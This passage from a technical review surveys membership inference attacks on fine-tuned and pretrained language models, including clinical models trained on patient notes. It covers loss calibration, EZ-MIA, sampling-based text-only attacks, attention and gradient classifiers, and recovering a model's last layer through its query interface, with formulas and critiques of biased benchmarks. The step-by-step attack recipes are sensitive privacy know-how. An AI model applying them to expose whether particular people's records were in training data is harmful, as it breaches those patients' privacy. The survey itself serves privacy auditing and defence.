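The loss attack failed most strikingly on a version of ClinicalBERT trained with the patient's name in front of every passage. Names are hard to predict, so the average loss on members rose from 1.61 to 2.14. The attack's AUC fell to 0.561, and at a false-positive rate of 10% it identified 7.8% of members, which is worse than guessing. The calibrated attack's AUC rose to 0.960, but some of that rise may be an artefact. Only the members in this test had names in front of them, so a text could score as a member partly because of its format.

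The choice of non-members affects the results too. When Mireshghallah and colleagues took them from i2b2, a separate collection of clinical notes, the loss attack's AUC rose from 0.662 to 0.812. The model generally predicts MIMIC-III notes better than other notes, so the loss partly reflects which collection a note comes from. The calibrated attack was less affected, with an AUC of 0.881.

The researchers also looked for features that would predict which texts their attack exposed. The number of digits did not help, and length helped only slightly and only in combination with other features. The most useful single feature was the number of symbols such as asterisks and dashes, probably because these characters follow fewer regular patterns than words.

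### Counting only the model's errors

Averaging over all of a text's tokens can hide evidence of membership if most tokens carry none. Ilić and colleagues argue that the evidence is concentrated at positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Their attack, EZ-MIA, uses only those positions.

A training step raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The increase is eighteen times as large when p is 0.1 as when p is 0.95. Training on a text should therefore raise the scores of its difficult tokens, even where the model still ranks another word higher. For a new text, any rise comes indirectly from training on other texts.

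The attack works as follows:

1. Run the text through the fine-tuned model and the base model.
2. Keep the positions where the fine-tuned model's most likely token is not the correct one.
3. At each of these positions, subtract the base model's log-probability for the correct token from the fine-tuned model's.
4. Add up the increases to get P, and the sizes of the decreases to get N. The score is P / N.

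Suppose a member has four such positions, with changes of +0.9, +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. Then P is 1.4, N is 0.2 and the score is 7. A non-member with changes of +0.5, −0.4, +0.2 and −0.3 scores 0.7 / 0.7 = 1. Multiplying all of a text's changes by the same positive number leaves its score unchanged, so a text does not score higher just because its probabilities swing widely.

The results for GPT-2 come from the same models as the calibrated-loss results above:

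| Dataset | AUC: loss | AUC: calibrated loss | AUC: EZ-MIA | TPR at 1% FPR: loss | TPR at 1% FPR: calibrated loss | TPR at 1% FPR: EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (encyclopedia) | 0.725 | 0.810 | 0.984 | 4.1% | 5.2% | 66.3% |
| AG News | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.950 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 39.4% |
| XSum (news) | 0.742 | 0.961 | 0.993 | 5.5% | 14.7% | 82.6% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA identified 14.0%, 9.8% and 33.1% of members on the three datasets. If one candidate in ten is a member, its flags would be correct 94%, 92% and 97% of the time. The XSum figure exceeds the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues ask for, and the other two are close to it. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, precision on XSum falls to 77%.

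Ilić and colleagues checked their explanation on WikiText. Fine-tuning moved the correct token up the model's ranking at 69.1% of error positions in members and 51.8% in non-members. The gap was much smaller at positions where the model guessed correctly, with figures of 32.1% and 27.8%. In a separate test on the largest GPT-2, counting the share of error positions where the probability rose worked slightly better than P / N (an AUC of 0.904 against 0.895), so the choice of positions matters more than the exact formula.

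This choice also means that EZ-MIA measures partial memorisation and leaves out the tokens that the model has memorised best. If fine-tuning raises a patient's surname from a probability of 0.001 to 0.9, the surname becomes the model's top guess and no longer counts towards the score. A text with many partly memorised tokens will still get a high score, but the score is a poor guide to whether one particular secret has leaked.

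EZ-MIA also works less well on some data. On DistilGPT2, a distilled version of GPT-2, it identified 22.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% when the training texts were medical research papers, but only 1.7% when they were emails. Its results are unreliable on short texts because they offer few error positions. In a test on the largest GPT-2, the non-members it wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, against 363 for all non-members. The attack also weakens with more training data. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, its AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training passages to 0.724 with 250,000. These tests did not include BERT or DistilBERT.

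A service can make EZ-MIA harder by limiting the probabilities it returns. On XSum, the largest GPT-2 model ranked the correct token below first at 50.6% of positions and outside its top five at 25.9%. A service that returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens would therefore hide about half of those the attack needs.

### Attacks that need only text

If a service returns no probabilities, an attacker can still sample from it many times. Hallinan and colleagues give the model the first half of a document and collect 50 continuations, or 100 for their tests on books. For each continuation, they calculate the share of the real second half that it reproduces in matching runs of words above a minimum length. They then combine these shares into a score for the document, for example by taking the highest. Testing a 400-token note with 50 continuations would take about 20,000 tokens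 of prompts and answers.

They tested the attack on fine-tuning data using TÜLU, a family of Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The AUC was between 0.72 and 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for attacks that used the loss, so an attacker who saw only text did nearly as well. The test may be too easy, though, because the non-members came from instruction datasets that TÜLU's developers had considered but not used. The attacks may partly have recognised which dataset a text came from.

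Calibration did worse than the raw loss in the same test, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.68. It used a smaller model as the reference instead of each model's own base. Hallinan and colleagues note that it is hard to know whether a reference model has memorised a text. If it has, subtracting its loss removes the evidence the attacker is looking for.

*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* presents *WPMIA*, which estimates the missing probabilities by sampling. For each word in the text, the attacker gives the model everything before that word and records the first word of 100 answers. If the correct word appears 30 times, its estimated probability is about 0.3. The attacker repeats this with known non-members placed before the text, and again with known members, because the added text affects the probabilities of members and non-members differently. A 100-word text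 would need 30,000 samples.

Sampling is least accurate for unlikely words, which matter most to EZ-MIA. A word with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples and a 90% chance in ten. WPMIA reduces this problem by giving partial credit for words with similar meanings. The researchers used ten samples per word on commercial models to limit the cost, and on average identified 42% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

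That result concerns the models' original training data, and the test used older Wikipedia articles as members and newer ones as non-members. A model could predict older articles better because it knows more about older events. Hallinan and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. Their attack on GPT-4 had an AUC of 0.84 on a test with different articles, but only 0.57 when they compared old and revised versions of the same articles.

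The attacks differ a good deal in what they require:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost per text | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRa | Loss from the target and its base model | 2 model runs | Pythia, Llama |
| Masked likelihood ratio | Probabilities of masked tokens from the target and a reference model | About 20 model runs | BERT |
| EZ-MIA | Probability of every token, and the target's top guesses, plus the base model | 2 model runs | GPT-2, DistilGPT2 and larger models |
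| N-gram coverage | Text only | 50 to 100 continuations | Llama, TÜLU, OpenAI models and others |
| WPMIA | Text only, plus some known members and non-members | Up to 300 samples per word | Pythia, Llama, commercial models and others |

Both text-only attacks could in principle work on a fine-tuned GPT-2. As designed, neither attack applies to BERT or DistilBERT, because those models predict masked tokens instead of continuing a text.

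### When BERT only returns a label

Many organisations fine-tune BERT to classify texts and show users only the probability of each category. Shachor, Razinkov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Membership Inference Attacks against Classification Models*, attacked such classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, a close variant. They split the member and non-member texts into groups of 50 and trained a separate attack on each pair of groups. This improved the average accuracy and AUC by 4 to 11 percentage points over a single attack on all the texts.

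Much of that gain may be luck. For each pair of groups, the researchers tried several kinds of attack over five random splits and appear to have kept the one that scored best on the texts used to test it. With 50 test texts, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of 7 points, so the best of five guessing attacks would average about 58%, compared with about 52% for 1,000 test texts. Luck would also explain why the largest gain, 14 points, was on a model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one text can affect a model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of members identified never rose by more than 1.8 points.

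Xin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, used the outputs of fine-tuned BERT models to detect texts from BERT's original training data, with a precision of 0.77 to 0.87. The training texts came from Wikipedia and books, while the non-training texts included film reviews and example sentences from grammar tests, so an attack could separate the two groups by style without detecting any memorisation.

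### A recent clinical model

Nemecek and colleagues tried two further kinds of attack on Llemr. In the first, they had ChatGPT paraphrase each question and answer, since an outsider would rarely know the exact wording. The AUC was 0.540, almost the same as with the original text, although that attack was already only slightly better than chance. The second kind used the tokens that the model found least likely, and its AUC was at most 0.549.

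Llemr may leak little, but these results are weak evidence that it is safe. The researchers had the model as it was before fine-tuning but did not report an attack that used it for calibration. On GPT-2, an attack using only the loss identified at most 5.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while EZ-MIA identified 39% to 83% of members of the same training sets.

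## Membership inference from attention weights and gradients

In the 2021 clinical-notes study, classifiers trained on attention weights or gradients outperformed an untrained threshold on the loss. Newer attacks summarise attention and gradients in more detail, and their reported scores are far higher.

Many of those scores come from tests on pretraining data, the public text a developer first trains a model on. It is normally harder to detect than fine-tuning data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that common attacks did little better than guessing on pretraining data, and attributes this to the enormous volume of text and to models training on it only about once.

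### Changes in attention between layers

The 2021 study measured how focused each attention head was. Zaree and colleagues developed AttenMIA, which measures how attention changes from one layer to the next and when the attacker edits the text. They present it as the first attention-based attack on language models, although the 2021 study used attention almost five years earlier.

For one head, the attention weights form a table A, in which A(i, j) is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. AttenMIA compares the table of each head with the table of the same-numbered head in the next layer. Three of its five measures describe how similar the two tables are: their correlation, the size of their differences, and the KL divergence between matching rows (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical). The other two measures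 follow the average position that a token attends to:

c(i) = the sum, over every position j, of j × A(i, j)

drift(i) = the absolute difference between c(i) in one layer and c(i) in the next

If a token spreads its attention over positions 1, 2 and 3 with shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the average position it attends to is 0.1 + 0.4 + 2.1 = 2.6. If the shares in the next layer are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average position is 1.5 and the drift is 1.1. The attack keeps the mean and variance of the drift over all tokens. For BERT-base, this design would give 11 pairs of layers × 12 heads × 5 measures, or 660 numbers per text. The pairing of heads is arbitrary, since heads with the same number in neighbouring layers have no special connection, but a classifier can still learn from it because it is the same for every text.

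The attacker also makes three kinds of edit: dropping a few tokens at fixed positions, replacing some tokens with unrelated ones, and putting a known non-member passage in front of the text. For each head, the attack compares the original table A with the table A′ from the edited text:

shift = (1 / T) × the sum, over every token i and position j, of A(i, j) × log(A(i, j) / A′(i, j))

T is the number of tokens. If an edit changes a row from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, that row contributes 0.085 before the division by T.

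Zaree and colleagues reason that an edit turns a memorised text into one the model has never seen, whereas a new text was already unfamiliar. When they removed seven tokens from texts given to OPT-6.7B, the attention on members changed more than the attention on non-members, but elsewhere in the paper they write that attention on members is more stable. The attack works in either case because its classifier learns the direction of the difference from examples, but the contradiction makes their explanation of why it works less secure.

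Zaree and colleagues trained and tested that classifier, a small neural network, by five-fold cross-validation on each benchmark's labelled texts. The attacker therefore needs texts already known to be members or non-members, as the white-box attacker did in 2021.

The highest scores came from WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages. On 32-token passages, AttenMIA reached an AUC of 0.996 against a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and identified 87.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Zaree and colleagues also used MIMIR, a benchmark made from seven parts of the Pile. The table gives results for Pythia-6.9B on both benchmarks, using the features from edited texts. Perplexity is a rescaled form of the loss.

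| Test texts | AUC: perplexity | AUC: AttenMIA | TPR at 1% FPR: AttenMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 tokens | 0.64 | 0.98 | 66.0% |
| WikiMIA, 128 tokens | 0.61 | 0.92 | 17.5% |
| MIMIR, Wikipedia | 0.64 | 0.73 | 20.7% |
| MIMIR, general web pages | 0.54 | 0.71 | 6.3% |
| MIMIR, GitHub code | 0.88 | 1.00 | 95.4% |
| MIMIR, average of seven sources | 0.70 | 0.87 | 51.4% |

On the smallest model tested, Pythia-1.4B, each kind of edit alone gave an average AUC of 0.77 on MIMIR, and all three together gave 0.83. Every layer of that model contained some evidence of membership, and the attack worked best when it used all 24.

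These tests used models as released, with no fine-tuning. Zaree and colleagues report no membership AUC for GPT-2. They used it only in an extraction test, in which it continued 14,000 short openings from web pages. They kept the 1,000 continuations most similar to the real pages and the 1,000 least similar. AttenMIA's score correlated with similarity at 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the best baseline, which combines the loss with the text's compressed size.

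This is weak evidence that the attack finds memorised text. Keeping only the extremes tends to raise a correlation, and similarity to the real page doesn't prove the page was in GPT-2's training data. One of the paper's two examples of successful extraction is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could continue correctly without having memorised any particular page.

### Why WikiMIA scores are too high

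WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A model trained between those dates could have seen only the older pages. But the two groups also differ in subject matter, names and dates, so an attacker can tell them apart without querying any model.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) inferred membership without using a model. They extracted every date in a passage and classified the passage as a member if the latest date was before 2023. This identified 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack on a real model. A classifier trained on the words in 80% of the passages identified 94.7% of members in the rest.

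Even a small gap in time can make the text of members and non-members differ. In another benchmark, the members were scientific papers from February 2023 and the non-members were papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain the term "GPT-4" or a marker for one conference's submissions. Checking for a few telltale words identified 2.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the best attack with access to a model.

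This matters particularly for AttenMIA because it trains its classifier on the benchmark's own labels. Attention on a passage full of unfamiliar names from 2023 may look different from attention on an older passage, whether or not the model trained on the older one. If it does, training would push the classifier to use that difference. The results in the table are consistent with this explanation. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.64 on Wikipedia passages in both benchmarks, but AttenMIA's AUC fell from 0.98 on the short WikiMIA passages to 0.73 on MIMIR. The lengths of the passages may account for some of the fall.

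Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop with Min-K%, an attack that averages the log-probabilities of a text's least likely tokens. On Pythia-1.4B, its best AUC was 0.549 when members and non-members came from random splits of the Pile. They suspect that its better published results on WikiMIA came from the difference in dates between members and non-members.

MIMIR has no date gap of that kind, so AttenMIA's average AUC of 0.87 there is more informative. But MIMIR excludes non-members that overlapped heavily with the training text, and *SoK* (2024) warns that cleaning data after the split can introduce new differences between members and non-members. A classifier trained on labelled examples could learn these differences. On GitHub code, for instance, the filter might remove a non-member file made up mostly of standard boilerplate but keep a similar member.

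*FiMMIA* (2025) reports that recent text benchmarks, including one from Hallinan and colleagues, still have severe differences between members and non-members. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *OLMo-Detect*, using OLMo 2, a model family with fully public training data. They matched members to non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They also discarded any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training text. A classifier that saw only the words in each passage then had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance.

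Under these conditions, the best of 15 untrained attacks and the best of three trained ones both had an average AUC of 0.68. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUCs of the untrained attacks changed by up to 0.42. None of the 18 attacks used the model's weights, so it is still unknown how much of AttenMIA's lead would remain in such a test.

A hospital's fine-tuned model allows a fairer test, since members and non-members can come from the same pool of patients, as they did in the 2021 study. With such a model, an attacker could also compute the same attention measures on the base model and subtract them, which would remove much of what depends on the text alone. AttenMIA does not make this correction.

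### Why a fitted text has a small gradient

Suppose a model chooses between three words and gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.2 and 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to each word's raw score is the word's probability, minus 1 for the correct word, so here the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If training raises the correct word's probability to 0.98 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, the gradients become −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Backpropagation computes the gradients of all the model's parameters by multiplying these numbers back through the network, so those gradients tend to shrink too.

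This argument applies to any text the model predicts well, including text it never saw. A stock phrase in a new patient's note has a small gradient for the same reason it has a low loss. An attack therefore needs to correct the gradient for the difficulty of the text, just as it does the loss.

Wang and colleagues give another argument, which they call only a loose motivation for their attack. If training has brought the model close to a minimum of its loss, the average gradient over all the training texts is close to zero. But the gradients of individual texts can still be large. For example, if two members have gradients of (3, 1) and (−3, −1), the gradients cancel.

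*ImpMIA* summarises a 2019 finding that, in classifiers, the size of a record's gradient was the most informative white-box signal of membership. In language models, gradient size alone has been a poor guide. Wang and colleagues tested several measures of it on Pythia models. The only one that worked was the largest single value in the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent the text's tokens at the network's input. On Pythia-1B, this measure had an AUC of 0.667 but identified no members at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. On Pythia-2.8B, it did slightly worse than guessing.

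### A classifier on gradient norms

Wang and colleagues got much better results by giving a classifier many measurements of the gradient instead of one. For each layer they calculated three norms, each a different measure of the gradient's size. For gradient values of 0.3 and −0.4, the sum of the absolute values is 0.7, the square root of the sum of squares is 0.5, and the largest absolute value is 0.4. Comparing the three shows whether a gradient is spread evenly or concentrated in a few parameters. The 2021 study used only the sum of squares.

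The researchers added the same three norms for the gradient with respect to the input vectors, for a total of about 1,170 numbers per text for Pythia-6.9B. As in the 2021 study, "layer" must mean something closer to a single weight matrix or bias vector.

They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, each 2,048 tokens long, and tested them on 2,000 more of each. All the texts came from the Pile, whose creators had already divided it into training and validation sets, so there was no date gap to exploit. The results for Pythia-1B were:

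| Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.534 | 0.25% |
| Largest value of the input gradient | 0.667 | 0% |
| Gradient norms, logistic regression | 0.786 | 5.5% |
| Gradient norms, neural network | 0.777 | 22.0% |

The two classifiers had almost the same AUC, but the neural network identified four times as many members at the low false-positive rate. If one candidate in ten is a member, 83% of the candidates the neural network flags would be members. Its advantage came mostly from the parameter gradients. It still identified 21.1% of members without the input gradients, but only 4.2% with the input gradients alone.

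The norms also worked better than random projection, which compresses the gradient while keeping more of its direction and roughly preserving the distances between gradients. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.786 with the norms and 0.591 with the projected gradients.

The attack's success varied erratically with model size. At the same false-positive rate, the neural network identified 14.4% of members on Pythia-6.9B, 7.1% on the smallest model and only 0.75% on Pythia-2.8B, where its AUC was 0.537. An auditor using it could wrongly conclude that Pythia-2.8B was safe.

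The attack also depends heavily on labelled data. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members instead of 10,000 of each, the AUC on Pythia-1B was still 0.734, but the share of members identified fell from 22.0% to 5.8%. Few outsiders have such labelled data, but an auditor might. SAFR AI Lab's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, the team's own summary of its research, suggests that a company under investigation could hand over its weights and about 1,000 training texts instead of its whole training set.

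All of these results concern pretraining data. Wang and colleagues did not run the gradient classifier on their fine-tuned models, where FLoRa had already detected members almost perfectly without gradients.

### Part of the gradient without the weights

An attacker can sometimes compute part of the gradient from outputs alone. A language model multiplies its final hidden state h by a matrix W to get one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary but only 768 numbers in its hidden state, so for any prompt, its list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 768 columns of W.

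Earlier research had exploited this to steal the last layer of two OpenAI models through their public interface. Wang and colleagues simulated the theft and turned it into a membership attack:

1. Collect the scores for many prompts and use a standard matrix decomposition to recover W multiplied by some unknown matrix A.
2. For each candidate text, use the recovered matrix to work out h, distorted by the inverse of A.
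3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw scores, which requires only the model's probabilities and the correct tokens.
4. Multiply that gradient by the distorted h. The result is the gradient of W, distorted in the same way for every text.
5. Compress it and train a classifier on labelled texts, as in the white-box attack.

Because the distortion never changes, the classifier can learn to compensate for it. On Pythia-1B, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.694, higher than any attack that used only the loss. But it identified 1.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, compared with 22.0% for the best white-box classifier. SAFR AI Lab describes the two as comparable at low false-positive rates, which is inconsistent with the paper's figures.

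The last-layer attack reached an AUC of 0.664 on Pythia-2.8B, higher than the white-box classifiers. An attacker with the weights can compute the same last-layer gradient, so the white-box classifiers failed on that model because of how they summarized the gradients, not because the gradients lacked information.

If a hospital offers only a query service, returning raw scores or full probabilities still reveals part of the white-box signal. With a fine-tuned model, the attacker may not even need to steal W, because the base model's W is public and could serve as an approximation if fine-tuning changed it only slightly. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

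### Nudging the model away from a text

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, use the gradient differently. Instead of measuring it, they take one step along it, in the direction that makes the model worse at the candidate text, and observe how the model reacts. They tested the attack on questions with short answers:

1. Give the model the question and record three numbers: the loss on the first token of the answer, the raw score for that token, and the projection of the final hidden state onto a fixed random direction (a single number that says how far the hidden state points that way).
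2. Change the parameters by 0.01 times the gradient, so that the loss goes up.
3. Record the same three numbers again, and the distance that the hidden state moved.
4. Feed all seven numbers to a logistic regression trained on labelled examples.

Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with between one and four billion parameters, on the members of three question-and-answer datasets. The G-Drift attack's AUC ranged from 0.90 to nearly 1.00 and was the highest of seven attacks in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations.

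The tests were much easier than a real attack would be. The researchers fine-tuned the models specifically to memorise the members strongly. Some non-members were facts about events after the model's training, and others were questions paired with wrong answers. If a non-member gives Rome as the capital of France, any competent model assigns that answer a low probability, with or without fine-tuning. A classifier could therefore score well by separating true answers from false ones.

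The gradient step contributed little. On the WikiMIA questions, with Llama-3.2 1B as the target, the full attack had an AUC of 0.960, which fell to 0.950 when Ranjan and colleagues removed all four numbers recorded after the step. The AUC also fell by about 0.01 on the other two models. The three remaining numbers need no gradient, and two come directly from the model's outputs. It is also unclear why the attack works. The changes in loss were nearly identical for members and non-members (0.302 and 0.300 on a normalised scale), and only the change in the projection differed clearly.

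### Gradients and loss on the same fine-tuned models

For a hospital, the most important comparison is between attacks on the same fine-tuned model, which Ran and colleagues provide in LoRA-Leak. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (the largest GPT-2), Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2 7B on news articles (AG News), chatbot conversations (OAsst) and medical exam questions (MedQA), using 8,000 to 10,000 training texts per dataset. They trained only LoRA's add-on matrices and stopped after three epochs, since much more training made the models' predictions on new texts worse. For each model, they tested 512 members and 512 non-members chosen at random from the same dataset.

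Two of their attacks score a text by the size of a gradient. One uses the gradient of the add-on matrices and the other uses the gradient of the input vectors. The attack that did best on Llama-2 needs no gradients. Called Min-K%++, it starts from the observation that a low probability means different things in different places. At each position i, it calculates:

z(i) = (log p(correct token) − μ) / σ

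Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all possible tokens at that position, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The attack averages z over the K% of positions where the correct token was least expected. A higher average suggests membership.

Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.2. If the model gave 0.7 to another token and 0.1 to a third, z is −1.15. The model was confident and wrong, which suggests that it had not learned this text. If the probabilities were instead 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, z is only −0.19, because no token was much more likely than the rest. The loss is the same in both cases. To compute z, the attacker needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. A service that returns only the top few probabilities doesn't supply this, but a fully black-box attacker, as Jagannatha and colleagues define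 the term, could have it.

Ran and colleagues also calibrated the attacks by comparing each score with the same score from the base model. They could not do this for the gradient of the add-on matrices, since the base model has no such matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning, as in the 2021 study, adds no matrices, so an attacker could calibrate every gradient norm.

The table lists the AUCs. MoPe, in the last row, is a white-box attack that uses no gradients. It adds random noise to the model's parameters several times and measures how much the loss on the text rises.

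| Attack | Llama-2: AG News | Llama-2: OAsst | Llama-2: MedQA | GPT-2 XL: AG News | GPT-2 XL: OAsst | GPT-2 XL: MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 | 0.558 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| Loss, calibrated | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 | 0.578 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Gradient norm of the add-on matrices | 0.669 | 0.546 | 0.600 | 0.568 | 0.512 | 0.545 |
| Gradient norm of the input | 0.650 | 0.567 | 0.624 | 0.581 | 0.540 | 0.555 |
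| Gradient norm of the input, calibrated | 0.679 | 0.588 | 0.613 | 0.566 | 0.539 | 0.541 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 | 0.570 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| Min-K%++, calibrated | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 | 0.603 | 0.517 | 0.566 |
| MoPe, calibrated | 0.731 | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.552 | 0.546 | 0.592 |

The gradient norm of the add-on matrices beat the raw loss by at most 0.021, and the calibrated loss beat that gradient norm in all six columns. On Llama-2, the base model's loss was therefore more useful to an attacker than this gradient, and the full list of token probabilities was more useful than either. Calibrated Min-K%++ exceeded the best gradient score by 0.086 on AG News and by more than 0.13 on the other two datasets.

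The results for GPT-2 XL are less clear because its AUCs are all close to 0.5, where the standard error is about 0.018 with 512 texts in each group. Calibrated Min-K%++ was the best attack on AG News, while MoPe was the best on the conversations and exam questions, by margins of 0.006 and 0.023. These differences are too small to rank the attacks with confidence. The results also give little reason to think that an attacker gains much from using a gradient norm on GPT-2.

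On AG News, Ran and colleagues also tried replacing the base model as the reference with a model fine-tuned on other news summaries, or with one fine-tuned on text generated by the target model. Both were generally less useful than the base model, and both required extra training.

The AUCs for GPT-2 XL are far below the 0.742 that Ilić and colleagues got with the loss alone on the smallest GPT-2, also after three epochs on 10,000 AG News texts. The two teams used different training settings, which can evidently matter more than the choice of attack. Longer training also narrows the differences between attacks. After ten epochs, the best AUC on Llama-2 approached 1.0, and Ran and colleagues found that all the attacks scored similarly high.

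The comparison in LoRA-Leak leaves out the strongest gradient attack, a classifier trained on hundreds of gradient norms. Each gradient attack it tests reduces millions of gradient values to one number, and on Pythia-1B a single norm had already done much worse than such a classifier. The comparison also gives only AUCs, not the TPR at low FPR. Like the 2021 study, LoRA-Leak does not compare a classifier trained on gradient norms with one trained on token probabilities from the same labelled texts.

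## Whether a model's weights can reveal more than its loss

In Ran and colleagues' tests, the calibrated loss always outperformed the gradient norm of the add-on matrices. Either the weights hold little information beyond the loss, or a gradient norm is a poor way to extract it. Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions about whether the weights reveal more than the loss because they make different assumptions about training.

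### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, treat training as partly random, so that the same records could produce many different sets of weights θ. They assume that the probability of each set depends only on its total loss over the training records:

probability of θ ∝ e^(−total training loss / T)

The temperature T sets how random training is. When T is close to zero, training almost always ends at the weights with the lowest loss.

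Suppose an attacker knows all the other training records and wants to know whether record z was among them. Let p(θ) be the probability of getting weights θ by training on the others alone. Adding z to the training data adds its loss to the total, which multiplies p(θ) by e^(−loss of z / T):

P(θ, if z is a member) = p(θ) × e^(−loss of z / T) / A(z)

P(θ, if z is not a member) = p(θ)

A(z) is the average of e^(−loss of z / T) over all the weights that training without z could produce. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. When the attacker divides the first line by the second, p(θ) cancels, and the logarithm of the result is:

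log ratio = (τ(z) − loss of z) / T, where τ(z) = −T × log A(z)

The weights now matter only through the loss on z. The threshold τ(z) is roughly the loss that models trained without z typically have on z. An attacker who can estimate τ(z) well therefore gains nothing from having the weights. The same is true of an attacker who doesn't know the other records and has to average over their possible values.

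For example, let T be 1, and suppose that training without z is equally likely to produce a model with a loss on z of 1, 2 or 3. A(z) is then 0.184 and τ(z) is 1.69. If the attacked model has a loss of 1 on z, the log ratio is 0.69, and an attacker who initially gave z a 50% chance of being a member should raise that to 67%.

Calibration with a base model is one way to estimate τ(z). Calibration matters a great deal for text, but it mattered little in the 2019 experiments on images. Sablayrolles and colleagues trained 30 extra models to set a threshold for each image in a ten-class dataset. The thresholds were nearly the same for every image, and the attack's accuracy rose only from 77.1% to 77.6%.

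One of their attacks does use the weights. It compares the target's weights with those of a model trained without the record, and measures how closely the difference matches the direction in which training on the record would move the weights. On a small logistic regression, it was 57.0% accurate, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold. This is consistent with their theorem because, to a first approximation, the score equals the record's loss under the other model minus its loss under the target, which is a calibrated loss.

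Jebreel and colleagues cite this result as one reason for reviewing only black-box attacks. In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) used it to build an attack that matches or beats the strongest black-box attacks with much less computation.

### Why ordinary training breaks the argument

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that ordinary training does not produce the distribution that the 2019 proof assumes. One training method produces it by adding calibrated random noise to each step and shrinking the steps towards zero. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, takes steps of a fixed size on random batches and stops after a limited number of them.

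Their own analysis needs the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the trained weights. They make three main assumptions:

1. Near its minimum, the loss is quadratic, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl.
2. Training has run long enough to reach a stationary state, in which the weights jitter around the minimum without drifting.
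3. Removing one record changes neither the Hessian nor the value of the loss at the minimum.

They also borrow a formula for the jitter that assumes each record's loss is close to the average loss.

From these assumptions they derive a membership score. Without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, it is:

score = loss of z / (1 + μ) − (1/η) × [ (1/n) × ‖H⁻¹g‖² + 2 × (H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g) ]

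n is the number of training records, η is the learning rate, and μ is the momentum, the share of each step that carries over into the next. The vector g is the gradient of the loss on z, G is the average gradient over the other training records, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. The attacker needs the weights to compute the gradients and the Hessian.

When a model is exactly at the minimum, the gradients of all its training records add up to zero. If z is a member, the other records' gradients must add up to −g, so the bracketed term equals −‖H⁻¹g‖²/n, which raises the score. If z is not a member, the other records' gradients already add up to zero, so the bracketed term equals +‖H⁻¹g‖²/n, which lowers the score. In effect, the attack tests whether the known records alone account for the final weights.

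Suri and colleagues argue that a low loss still points to membership, even though the loss of z has a positive sign in this formula, because the terms in brackets also grow with the loss and outweigh it. They concede that one step of this argument is not rigorous.

### Records with the same loss and different scores

Suppose a model has two parameters and its Hessian is diag(10, 0.1), so the loss curves steeply along the first parameter and only slightly along the second. Two records have the same loss, and their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both gradients have length 1, so an attack that uses only the loss and the gradient norm cannot distinguish the records.

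Multiplying the two records' gradients by the inverse Hessian gives (0.1, 0) and (0, 10), with squared lengths of 0.01 and 100. In a training set of 100 records, adding the first record would move the minimum by 0.001 and adding the second would move it by 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a model exactly at the minimum, membership shifts the first record's score by 0.01 in either direction and the second record's by 100, so the second record is much easier to detect.

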